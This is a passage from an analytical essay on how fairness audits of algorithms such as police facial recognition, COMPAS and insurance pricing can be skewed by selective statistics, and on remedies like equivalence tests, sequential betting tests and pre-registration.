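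The software's results in street use are more relevant to the setting that the police use. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Eight of the ten were for Black people. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

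Whether eight false alerts out of ten involving Black people is a statistically significant imbalance depends on who walked past the cameras. The 95% interval for that share runs from 44% to 97%, so the imbalance is non-significant only if at least 44% of false alerts would be expected to involve Black people. About 13.5% of Londoners were Black in the 2021 census, and even in a sample this small, eight out of ten would be overwhelming evidence against that benchmark. The expected share could be higher than 13.5%, because the police send the cameras to particular areas and because the mix of faces on a watchlist affects who gets falsely matched. But if a watchlist with many Black people on it explained the imbalance, the imbalance would not be due to chance.

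By April 2026, the police were describing the evidence more confidently. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* states that the laboratory found the system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds the force uses (at least 0.60 and typically 0.64). "Balanced" is a stronger claim than the laboratory's finding of no significant variation. The finding also covers only one version of the software. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had raised this objection with members of Parliament, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

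The court case that prompted the statement didn't resolve the question of bias. One claimant, Shaun Thompson, is a Black man whom officers stopped near London Bridge after the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court of Justice upheld the police policy, rejecting the claimants' argument that it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The claimants did not bring a challenge under the public sector equality duty, and the court said it was not concerned with the merits of the technology. It was "not persuaded" on the evidence before it that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful, but it did not find that the software treats groups equally.

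The judgment also describes a privacy safeguard that makes bias harder to measure. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it doesn't match, so an auditor can't use it later to work out the ethnic mix of the people scanned. Someone would have to record the crowd's ethnic mix at the time.

### Two tests of the same technology in Essex

Essex Police used different software, made by Corsight. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a test in which University of Cambridge academics had 188 actors walk past police cameras in Chelmsford. The software recognised about half the people on the watchlist, and it was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. It misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were Black. If ethnicity made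 no difference, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would be about 4%.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same technology, using video from its 2022 tests. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, but the variation between groups was not significant. Three people had false alerts, which the laboratory considered too few for a significant difference. It therefore rated the software equitable at that setting. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, the variation in false alerts was significant, and the laboratory rated the software not equitable.

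Both the Cambridge and laboratory tests found that the software recognised Black men or Black participants more readily, and they differ mainly in whether the gap reached significance. A police force could cite the laboratory's result and a campaign group could cite Cambridge's. The test conditions also differed, since the Cambridge test recognised only about half of the people on its watchlist and the laboratory's recognised 89%. Averaging the two verdicts would make little sense, but comparing the sizes of the gaps and their intervals would show less conflict than comparing the words "significant" and "not significant".

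Essex Police paused its deployments because of what a spokesperson called "potential bias". It worked with the supplier to review the results and update the software, sought another academic assessment and revised its procedures. It then said it was confident it could resume using the cameras. The pause shows that a public body won't always choose the more convenient of two results, although the force had commissioned the unfavourable study itself.

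### Discrimination lawsuits in the United States

In a US discrimination lawsuit, the rules of evidence give each side a reason to prefer one statistical result. The law restricts intentional discrimination and, in many settings, practices with a disparate impact, which harm one protected group more than another without sufficient justification. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three steps. The claimant must first show a disparity. The defendant can then argue that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Even if that argument succeeds, the practice is unlawful when a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

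The claimant must first show a disparity, or the case ends. A defendant who persuades the court that the gap is not significant therefore never has to justify the algorithm or disclose whether a fairer one was available. If the claimant shows a significant gap, the defendant must do both but can still win.

In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a Supreme Court case, the size of the disparity depended heavily on which area was used for comparison. The federal government accused a suburban school district near St. Louis of intentionally discriminating against Black teachers. Courts use the same statistics to establish a disparity in disparate-impact cases, which don't require proof of intent. Over two school years, 15 of the 405 teachers the district hired (3.7%) were Black. The government compared this with the St. Louis area, including the city, where 15.4% of teachers were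 Black. The district wanted to exclude the city, which reduced the comparison figure to 5.7%.

If the district hired without regard to race from a pool in which a share $p$ of teachers were Black, the expected number of Black teachers among 405 would be $405p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{405\,p(1-p)}$. The two comparisons give

$$\frac{62.4-15}{7.3} \approx 6.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{23.1-15}{4.7} \approx 1.7$$

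standard deviations. The first result is far beyond chance, and the second has a p-value of about 0.08. Both sides had a reasonable argument. Teachers in the city could apply to the suburb, but the city had been trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black, which could have drawn Black teachers away from suburban jobs. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which comparison was appropriate.

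Pooling the years mattered in the same case. With the 5.7% benchmark, the shortfall was about 1.6 standard deviations in the first year and 0.8 in the second, so the district would have benefited from presenting each year separately. Two more years of identical hiring would have brought the combined shortfall to about 2.5 standard deviations, which is significant. The employment class actions that Bielby and Coukos described involve the same conflict over pooling on a larger scale. Pooling is appropriate if one policy governs all the decisions, but decisions that local managers make independently should be analyzed separately. The parties' statistical disputes are therefore often about how the company makes decisions.

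The four-fifths rule gives both sides another measure to cite. A small employer can fail it without a statistically significant gap, as the first hypothetical company did. A large employer that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women passes easily with a ratio of 0.96, but the gap is significant, with a p-value of about 0.005. A claimant would cite the ratio against the small employer and the significance test against the large one, and each employer would cite the other measure in its defence.

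The large employer's chances would depend partly on where the case was heard. In a 2017 count quoted by Auerbach and colleagues, Tobia found that three federal appeals courts (the First, Third and Tenth Circuits) opposed considering practical significance, that is, whether a disparity is large enough to matter in practice. Six (the Second, Fourth, Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh) endorsed considering it, and three had no clear precedent. In Boston, which is in the First Circuit, the 2-point gap could be enough to establish a disparity, as happened in the city's drug-testing case. In New York, which is in the Second, the employer could argue that the gap was too small. The same expert could sincerely emphasise practical significance in one case and ignore it in another, because the law gives it different weight.

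The parties also have an incentive to select results at the third step. Auerbach and colleagues propose a test of whether an alternative algorithm would be both fairer and more accurate. An analyst finds a candidate using part of the data and tests it on the rest, so the p-value depends on how the data are split. An analyst who wants to show that a better algorithm exists could repeat the random split and report the smallest p-value. Auerbach and colleagues model that strategy, but a defendant's analyst could just as easily report the largest p-value.

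The federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. In 2024 the Department of Justice still advised agencies to decide whether a disparity was "large enough to matter" when investigating organisations that receive federal money. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement, and in December 2025 the department removed disparate-impact liability from its own rules for those organisations. Neither step repealed the employment statute, so workers and job applicants can still bring their own cases. They usually have less money for experts than a federal agency does, and they need the employer's records before they can test for a disparity.

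### What opponents can find out, and what they can't

Opponents are good at supplying figures that the other side left out. In an earlier dispute about the Metropolitan Police's cameras, the police gave an error rate of 0.1% and University of Essex researchers gave one of 81%. As the technology site Verdict explained, the police had divided the false matches by everyone the cameras scanned, while the researchers had divided them by the number of matches. A reader who saw only one figure would think that the system made mistakes either almost never or most of the time. Both calculations were correct, and together they show that the system rarely raised an alert but was usually wrong when it did.

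Opponents can do this only if they have the data. ProPublica got the COMPAS scores through a public records request in a state with strong open-records laws, and its critics could find its mistake because they had the data too. Even with full data, opponents look for what helps their case. The difference between high-risk men and women was in ProPublica's analysis from the start, but it had little bearing on an argument about race.

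Opponents will also struggle to establish why someone chose a method, and inferring the motive from the result alone could mislead them. In Mansfield's study, the criterion for equitability made it easier for the system to pass, which benefited the police who commissioned the study. But the laboratory also made choices that someone trying to hide bias would have been unlikely to make. It agreed its test strategy before collecting the data, used an unusually large watchlist that made bias easier to detect, declined to correct for multiple tests, and published the racial imbalance at lower thresholds.

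Internal records are better evidence of motive. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* draws on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council about a system for searching stored photographs. The council raised the match threshold, which significantly reduced bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. It reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The documents indicate that the forces wanted more leads and that the council already knew about the bias when it lowered the threshold. An outsider who saw only the final threshold could not have told whether the council knew about the bias or was trying to conceal it.

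## Statistical tests that guard against selection in both directions

Motives are hard to prove after an audit, so it helps to use tests whose results are hard to manipulate. An ordinary significance test limits false alarms but not missed gaps, and an equivalence test does the reverse. Other methods keep their guarantees even when an auditor searches through many groups, repeats a random split of the data or stops early, though most were designed to guard against selection in only one direction.

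### Making the data show that the gap is small

An equivalence test presumes that the gap is at least as large as a stated margin, $d$, and makes the data show that it is smaller. The method comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe the standard version, which consists of two one-sided tests. For selection rates and a margin of 5 percentage points, the steps are:

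1. Fix the margin before looking at the data.
2. Test whether the gap is below +5 points. Subtract 5 from the measured gap and divide by the standard error. The result must be below −1.645.
3. Test whether the gap is above −5 points. Add 5 to the measured gap and divide by the standard error. The result must be above 1.645.
4. Pass the algorithm only if both tests succeed.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval

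$$(p_1-p_2) \pm 1.645\sqrt{v_1+v_2}$$

lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end. The pair needs no multiple-comparison correction. If women are really at least 5 points worse off, the algorithm can pass only by getting through the test in step 2, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other test can only make passing harder.

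The algorithm fails if the whole interval lies outside the band, and the audit is inconclusive if the interval crosses an edge. Here are the second hypothetical company's rates of 50% and 40% at two sample sizes, and a fairer algorithm in a larger audit.

| Selection rates | People per group | 90% interval for the gap | Verdict with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 100 | −1.5 to 21.5 points | Inconclusive |
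| 50% and 40% | 1,000 | 6.4 to 13.6 points | Fail |
| 50% and 49% | 5,000 | −0.6 to 2.6 points | Pass |

The gaps in the first and last rows are both non-significant in an ordinary significance test (p = 0.16 and 0.32). But the first audit couldn't rule out a gap of 20 points, while the last ruled out a gap of 3 points.

### Small samples no longer produce clean results

With 100 people per group and selection rates near 50%, the 90% interval extends about 11.6 points either side of the measured gap, so the algorithm can't pass with a 5-point margin even if it selects exactly the same share of men and women. It can pass only with at least about 540 people per group. An algorithm with no true gap needs about 1,700 per group to have an 80% chance of passing. Splitting the company into ten departments of 100 men and 100 women doesn't help someone seeking a null result, because none of the departments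 could pass.

Knopov had run into this problem in an earlier experiment, which compared two ways of training a model with two runs of each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, well within the margin of 0.01, but the test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.33). Knopov and Shvai later calculated that the experiment had only about a 3% chance of doing so. Even if the two methods were identical, the test would have needed about 12 runs of each for an 80% chance.

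Equivalence tests also make it less productive for a null-seeker to search through several attributes. If an algorithm has gaps of exactly 5 points on five attributes, five independent equivalence tests give the null-seeker at most a 23% chance of at least one pass. With gaps of 10 points and 1,000 people per group, each test has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. With ordinary significance tests at 80% power, the null-seeker had a 67% chance of at least one non-significant result in five tests.

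A gap-seeker can exploit the reversal by auditing a fair algorithm with 100 people per group and announcing that the company "could not show that its algorithm is fair". The statement is true, but it would be true of any algorithm with selection rates near 50% in an audit of that size. An inconclusive result therefore has to be kept separate from both a fail and a pass.

Some tests allow a margin but still require evidence of a violation rather than evidence of fairness. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presumes that the gap lies within the tolerance unless there is enough evidence that it is larger, so a small audit would usually find no violation. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose separate tests for two purposes. One limits false accusations, so someone seeking a non-significant result would naturally choose it. The other, meant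 for early warnings, is designed to miss fewer violations.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's audit of software that helps decide whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. The company uses a significance test as a screen, then bases its main assessment on whether the confidence interval fits within a predefined tolerance band. This works if every group gets the second check. If only groups with significant gaps got it, small groups would be missed, because even large gaps are often not significant in small samples.

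Some groups fall in a "no-power zone", where no gap could be significant (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). An equivalence test is inconclusive for most such groups, which gives a vendor a reason to collect more data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports experiments in which metrics built from hypothesis tests also encouraged data collection.

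### The margin becomes the new choice

In the audit of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the interval runs from 6.4 to 13.6 points, so any margin below 6.4 gives a fail and any margin above 13.6 gives a pass. A null-seeker who sets the margin after seeing the interval can always get a pass. A gap-seeker can insist on a margin so small that passing would require an impractically large sample. With a margin of half a point, an audit of an algorithm with no gap would need about 171,000 people per group for an 80% chance of passing.

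Whether an algorithm passes can also depend on whether the margin is set in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose an algorithm selects 40 of 1,000 men and 10 of 1,000 women. The gap is 3 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.1, so the algorithm passes with a 5-point margin. But women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. A margin in percentage points is lenient when an algorithm selects few people, and a margin for the ratio would be stricter here.

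Someone other than the vendor therefore has to set the margin, and regulators have proposed some. A 2023 draft rule from the Colorado Division of Insurance on life insurance sets tolerances of 5 percentage points for approval rates and 5% of the average premium for prices. But the rule first requires a test of whether any racial gap is statistically significant, and a model with no significant gap passes without being compared with the tolerance. An insurer with little data could pass this way despite a large gap. An equivalence test with the same tolerances would prevent that.

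### Thirty-four car insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, built an audit procedure around equivalence tests, with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. They applied it to prices that ProPublica had collected from 34 Illinois car insurers. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry, in 923 zip codes. In 104 of those zip codes, at least half the residents were not white.

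They first compared prices in these 104 zip codes with prices elsewhere, controlling for average insurance losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer had to have a price gap of no more than 5% of the average premium ($18.51 a year) and a price ratio within the four-fifths band, which allows prices up to 25% higher. All 34 insurers failed, with estimated gaps of $34 to $158 a year.

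That result depended on the 5% margin. Under the four-fifths margin alone, the intervals in Huang and Hooker's full results would give 17 passes, 8 inconclusive results where the interval crosses the boundary, and 9 fails where it lies beyond the boundary, although Huang and Hooker write that none of the intervals comes near it. An insurer and its critic could therefore apply the same equivalence test to the same prices, each using an established margin, and reach opposite verdicts.

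The second part of the audit concerned proxy discrimination, in which a rating factor stands in for race. An auditor estimates how strongly a zip code's loss record affects the price, then adds an indicator for zip codes with a non-white majority and estimates the effect again. If the effect shrinks, the loss record had been doing some of the work of race. Call the two estimates $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\phi'$. The uncertainty of the change is

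$$\text{Var}(\hat\phi-\hat\phi') = \text{Var}(\hat\phi)+\text{Var}(\hat\phi')-2\,\text{Cov}(\hat\phi,\hat\phi')$$

The usual formula leaves out the last term, as though the two estimates came from separate data. Because they come from the same prices and move together, this greatly exaggerates the uncertainty. Including the term made the standard errors 92% smaller on average. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the effect of the loss record changed by 12.5%, which was 1.34 standard errors from zero under the usual formula and 15.73 under the corrected one.

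No insurer's change was significant under the usual formula, but all 34 insurers' changes were significant under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 insurers whose change was also larger than 10%. An insurer that wanted a non-significant result could have used the usual formula without searching for a favorable test.

The correction is sound in principle, but 34 significant results are much weaker evidence than they appear. In a regression of this kind, the change equals an insurer's price gap multiplied by a number that depends only on the zip codes. That number is about 0.09 for all the insurers because the quotes cover the same 923 zip codes. The results therefore all reflect the fact that zip codes with worse loss records are somewhat more likely to have a non-white majority. The formula also treats zip codes as independent draws, but insurers often set prices for whole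 territories, so a figure like 15.73 probably overstates the certainty.

The researchers chose the 10% threshold using their own judgement. They flagged Geico Indemnity at 10.2% but not Metropolitan Group Property and Casualty at 9.3%. This part of the audit wasn't an equivalence test, so it doesn't show that the 18 unflagged insurers are free of proxy discrimination.

The data also limit what the audit can show about any insurer. They describe neighbourhoods rather than individual customers, and contain quotes for one driver rather than the premiums people paid. The loss figures date from 2012 to 2014, while the prices are from 2017. The insurance industry had objected to ProPublica's original analysis because average losses across insurers may not match one company's risks. Huang and Hooker therefore present the audit as an illustration of their method.

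### "Fair for every group" and "unfair for some group"

If a company claims its algorithm is fair to five groups only when all five pass a fairness test, it doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. When the algorithm is unfair to even one group, the company can wrongly claim fairness only if that group passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding irrelevant attributes doesn't help the company, because each one adds another test the algorithm could fail.

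An audit that requires every group to pass needs a larger sample. If the algorithm is fair to all five groups and each independent test has an 80% chance of passing, all five pass only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 2,700 people on each side of every comparison, instead of 1,700.

A claimant who says the algorithm is unfair to at least one of the five groups does need to correct for multiple testing, as Rubin pointed out. So does a company that lists only the groups that passed, since a single group passing by chance would make the list wrong.

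Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed bounds that hold for a whole list of groups at once. They resample the audit data with replacement and calculate how far each group's estimate moves from its original value. They scale these movements so that small groups don't dominate, and record the largest. After many repetitions, they set the width of the bounds so that the largest movement stays within them 95% of the time. This method accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and women under 25, so it is less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

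These bounds remove much of the advantage of intra-metric fairness hacking because a group's bound remains valid even if a vendor or claimant picks that group from the list after seeing the results. The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In simulations with 100 or 200 observations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time. The auditor still decides which groups go on the list.

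Cherian and Candès also examined Northpointe's defence of COMPAS and found, with 90% confidence, that Black defendants labelled high risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label. When they split defendants by race, sex and age, their intervals supported Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value for several, but not all, groups of Black defendants.

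A weaker rule for flagging groups that an algorithm may harm limits the expected share of flags that are false, to 10% in one example, instead of the chance of any false flag. Applied to COMPAS, it flagged nearly every group of people under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 points above average. It also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for low predictive value.

Cherian and Candès justify the weaker rule by arguing that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of fairness. That is reasonable for an internal audit, where a flag leads to further investigation. It is less reasonable in a lawsuit, where a claimant can pick one flagged group and present the flag as established, even though the 10% limit applies to the flags on average and not to each one.

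A gap-seeker can also exploit how this rule sets its threshold. Suppose an auditor tests ten groups and the smallest p-value is 0.05. That group would need a p-value of 0.01 or less (10% × 1/10) to be flagged. If the auditor then adds ten overlapping subgroups with overwhelming gaps, the original group has the eleventh-smallest of 20 p-values. Its threshold rises to 0.055 (10% × 11/20), so the rule flags it. In a dispute, the bounds that hold for all groups at once are safer for both sides.

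### Combining many splits of the data

Auerbach and colleagues propose a test for finding a better algorithm, but its p-value depends on how the analyst splits the data. In each split, the candidate must be significantly fairer and significantly more accurate for each of two groups, so the p-value for the split is the largest from these three tests. To reduce the role of luck, the analyst repeats the process over many random splits and concludes that a better algorithm exists only if the median p-value is below half of alpha (0.025 when alpha is 0.05).

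The halving makes up for the overlap between splits. If no better algorithm exists, each split gives a p-value below 0.025 at most 2.5% of the time. The median p-value can be below 0.025 only when at least half of the splits give p-values below 0.025. If that happened in more than 5% of datasets, then more than half of 5%, or 2.5%, of all splits would give p-values below 0.025, which contradicts the 2.5% limit for each split.

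The researchers model an analyst who wants to find a better algorithm and can secretly rerun the procedure. They prove that, with enough splits, the median rule produces fewer false findings than a single split. Seven splits would be enough at an alpha of 5% if the p-values were independent, but p-values from one dataset usually aren't, so seven may be too few.

The proof doesn't cover a defendant's analyst, who wants a non-significant result, but part of the protection still applies. Suppose that 80% of random splits of a dataset give a p-value below 0.05 and 70% give one below 0.025. If the rule calls for a single split, an analyst who secretly tries five has a 67% chance of getting at least one non-significant result. If the rule instead compares the median p-value of seven splits with 0.025, the chance over five tries is about 49%. With the median of 101 splits, it is close to zero, because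 the median barely changes from one try to the next.

However, the stricter threshold favours the defendant. Suppose 60% of splits give a p-value below 0.05 but only 40% give one below 0.025. A single honest split would identify the better algorithm 60% of the time, but the median p-value of 101 splits would fall below 0.025 only about 2% of the time. Using the median makes the result more stable across splits, but the test can still have low power.

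The defendant's analyst can also search badly. Auerbach and colleagues prove that their test will detect an improvement in a large enough sample only if the search method is good enough to find one. An analyst who tries a poor method and finds nothing has learned little about whether a better algorithm exists. An equivalence test could show that one candidate offers no worthwhile improvement, but it could not show this for every possible candidate.

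The median rule fits a vendor better when the vendor claims that an existing algorithm's gap is small. The proof applies to any valid test, including an equivalence test. In an equivalence test, the vendor wants a low p-value, like the analyst in the model, and can't get one by repeating the split until a lucky test sample turns up.

### Stopping early

Testing repeatedly as data arrive gives a gap-seeker many chances of a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary sceptic who starts with $1 and bets against the algorithm's fairness. In each round, the algorithm assesses one man and one woman. Before seeing the results, the sceptic chooses a stake, $\lambda$. The sceptic's wealth is then multiplied by

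$$1+\lambda(Y_1-Y_2)$$

where $Y_1$ is 1 if the man advances and 0 if he doesn't, and $Y_2$ is the same for the woman. A negative stake is a bet that women do better.

If the algorithm is fair, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, so the sceptic can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the sceptic's wealth *ever* reaches $20 is then at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and declare a gap as soon as the wealth reaches $20. For any other significance level $\alpha$, the target is $1/\alpha$ dollars.

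If men advance at a rate of 50% and women at 40%, and the sceptic stakes 20% of their wealth each round, that wealth rises by 20% in the 30% of rounds where only the man advances and falls by 20% in the 20% of rounds where only the woman does. It grows by about 1% per round on average and reaches $20 after roughly 300 pairs. In practice, reaching $20 takes longer because the sceptic doesn't know the best stake and has to learn it from earlier rounds.

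Chugg and colleagues compared this betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health insurance data. The repeated tests produced far too many false positives unless they were corrected, and the corrected tests usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness. The betting test also detected when a fair model was replaced by an unfair one partway through, which is useful because companies update their models.

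None of this stops someone who wants a non-significant result from ending the audit while the sceptic has $15 and reporting no significant gap. The researchers also describe a version with a tolerance, but its null hypothesis is that the gap is within the tolerance, so stopping early still makes a non-significant result more likely.

Bets can also be used to test whether the gap is small. An auditor could open two accounts, one betting that the gap is below +5 points and the other that it is above −5, and pass the algorithm only after both have reached $20. This would be an equivalence test that stays valid under early stopping, and someone seeking a null result who stopped too soon could report only an inconclusive audit. For an algorithm that selects exactly half of each group, even one account would need about 1,200 pairs on average to reach $20 with the best stake.

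Two loopholes remain. First, an auditor can close a losing account and open a new one, for instance on the grounds that the vendor has updated its software. Second, an auditor could repeat the original method's optional last step, which is meant for audits that run out of data. In this step, the auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and declares a gap if the sceptic's wealth is at least 20 times that number. If the sceptic has $10, each draw has a 50% chance of leading the auditor to declare a gap. Chugg and colleagues stress that the auditor may draw only once, but an outsider would need a record of the draw to check this.

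*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* uses a different method, which can accept an algorithm as well as reject it. After each observation, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above 5 points with how well they fit a gap within 5 points. The audit rejects the algorithm if the larger gap fits 16 times better, but accepts it if the smaller gap fits only 4.75 times better. These settings favor someone seeking a null result. Requiring a factor of 19 in both directions would treat the two sides alike.

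In income-prediction experiments, this method needed only about 200 observations on average to reject models with a 17-point gap in selection rates. It performed worse when gaps were closer to the tolerance. For two models with equal-opportunity gaps of about 8 points, 70% to 80% of the audits were inconclusive, and the rest correctly rejected the model. Another model, with a gap of less than 1 point, was wrongly rejected in 2 of 20 audits. Unlike the $20 target in the betting test, the thresholds don't come with exact guarantees about error rates.

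### One algorithm can still pass and fail

All these methods require a metric to be chosen first. Suppose the first hypothetical company, with its 12-point gap in selection rates and no gap in equal opportunity, had 5,000 applicants of each sex in the same proportions. With a 5-point margin, the algorithm fails on selection rates (interval 10.4 to 13.6 points) but passes on equal opportunity (interval −2 to 2 points).

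Bounds that hold for several metrics at once would keep both results valid, but the company could still publish only one. The choice of control variables raises the same problem, since a company whose gap disappears after controlling for department can pass an equivalence test with that control and fail without it.

An equivalence test may even increase the company's incentive to choose a favorable metric. After a significance test, the company could say only that it had found no gap in equal opportunity. After an equivalence test, it can say that the data show any such gap to be smaller than 5 points. This claim is much stronger, but it still leaves out the 12-point gap in who gets an interview.

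## Pre-registration and full reporting

An equivalence test can't stop a company from publishing only the metric on which its algorithm passes. To prevent that, someone has to choose the metric before anybody knows the results. Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan for a study before collecting or looking at the data, so that readers can compare the plan with the final report. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it.

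Researchers developed pre-registration mainly to restrain people who want a significant result. Someone who wants a null result can often get one while following the registered plan faithfully, for instance by planning a single significance test on too few people. A plan for a fairness audit therefore also needs a large enough sample, a margin below which a difference counts as negligible, and a commitment to publish either result.

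### A plan for a fictional hiring tool

Suppose a retail chain uses software to decide which applicants get an interview, and the software advances about 30% of them. An outside auditor posts the following plan before collecting any data.

| Choice | Commitment | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Compare women with men; Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants each with white applicants; and people aged 40 or over with younger people | Searching for a group with a gap, or leaving one out |
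| Metric | Gap in the share of applicants who get an interview | Switching to a more convenient metric |
| Margin | 5 percentage points | Setting the margin after seeing the interval |
| Sample | Every applicant from 1 March until each group has 2,250 people, for at most 12 months, with no results calculated before then | Testing too few people, or stopping at a convenient moment |
| Exclusions | Remove only duplicate applications, without seeing the software's decisions | Dropping people who spoil the result |
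| Missing data | Report how many people didn't state their race, sex or age, and the lowest and highest gaps they could produce | Hiding a gap among people with no recorded group |
| Test | Run an equivalence test for each comparison, without control variables; the software passes overall only if it passes all five | Choosing the test or the controls afterwards |
| Publication | Publish every result within 60 days, whatever the verdict, and list any change to the plan with its date and reason | Withholding an unwelcome audit |

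The auditor also has to justify the metric and the margin. The metric here is justified because the software controls who gets an interview, and the auditor can't calculate equal opportunity because nobody has an independent measure of which applicants were qualified. The 5-point margin is slightly stricter than the four-fifths rule when the software advances 30% of one group, because a group 5 points behind has an impact ratio of 25/30, or 0.83.

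The sample size follows from the margin. If two groups have the same true rate, an 80% chance of passing one comparison requires

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 \times (1.645+1.28)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}440$$

people in each group. An 80% chance of passing all five comparisons requires about 2,250, if the tests are roughly independent. Some groups may never reach that number. If only 200 Asian applicants apply during the year, the interval will be too wide for the software to pass that comparison even with identical selection rates, and the auditor will have to publish an inconclusive result.

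The auditor can still look for gaps outside the plan, for instance among women over 40. Meding and Hagendorff recommend labelling such work as exploratory so that readers treat it with caution.

Some existing audits have taken steps towards pre-registration. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test of language models in advance, and the National Physical Laboratory agreed its test strategy before filming volunteers at police deployments. But the laboratory counted any non-significant variation as equitable, which is a lenient criterion even when announced early.

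### Whether registration changes results

In a widely cited study, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports with ordinary articles in psychology. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports.

The two sets of articles may have differed in other ways. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* describes the 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles as coming from the same outlets, but O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, points out that Scheel and colleagues did not match them by journal or topic. Scheel and colleagues found the ordinary articles by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis".

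O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. In articles with identifiable hypotheses, the data fully or partly supported an average of 46% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 78% in ordinary articles. The difference is 32 percentage points, compared with 52 in the earlier study. Closer matching may explain part of the smaller difference, but O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis in an article instead of only the first.

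Parapsychology is a useful check because, if psychic powers don't exist, only about 5% of tests should be significant. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 parapsychology papers, found that 11 of 131 tests in registered reports were significant (8.4%, with a 95% interval from 4.0% to 16.8%), which is consistent with chance. In the other papers, 66 of 232 tests were significant (28.4%), which is more than chance would explain.

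These comparisons still can't establish how much of the difference registration caused. Researchers choose whether to write a registered report, and those who expect a null result have the most to gain from guaranteed publication. Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, another comparison, acknowledges that causal conclusions are less certain because studies were not randomly assigned to the format.

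Registered reports combine a fixed plan with expert review and a promise to publish, and the promise alone could have a large effect. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* (2024) cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If half of all trials were positive, about two-thirds of the published ones would be positive, even without p-hacking.

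The main limitation of this evidence for fairness audits is that it comes from fields where researchers usually want a significant result. Where vendors want a null result, effective registration should make significant gaps more common in published audits, but none of these comparisons tested that prediction.

### When researchers depart from their plans

Registration has less effect if nobody checks the final report against the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this check for every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies. The published articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, which are the main results a trial sets out to measure, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes.

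Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct, so they did not penalise researchers for changing a plan with good reason. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

Other researchers have found similar problems. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found that 104 of 212 trials had changed their primary outcome, and only 16 of those 104 gave a justification. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports* describes a review of brain-research plans that had led to 92 published papers. Only 15 of those papers fully followed their plans.

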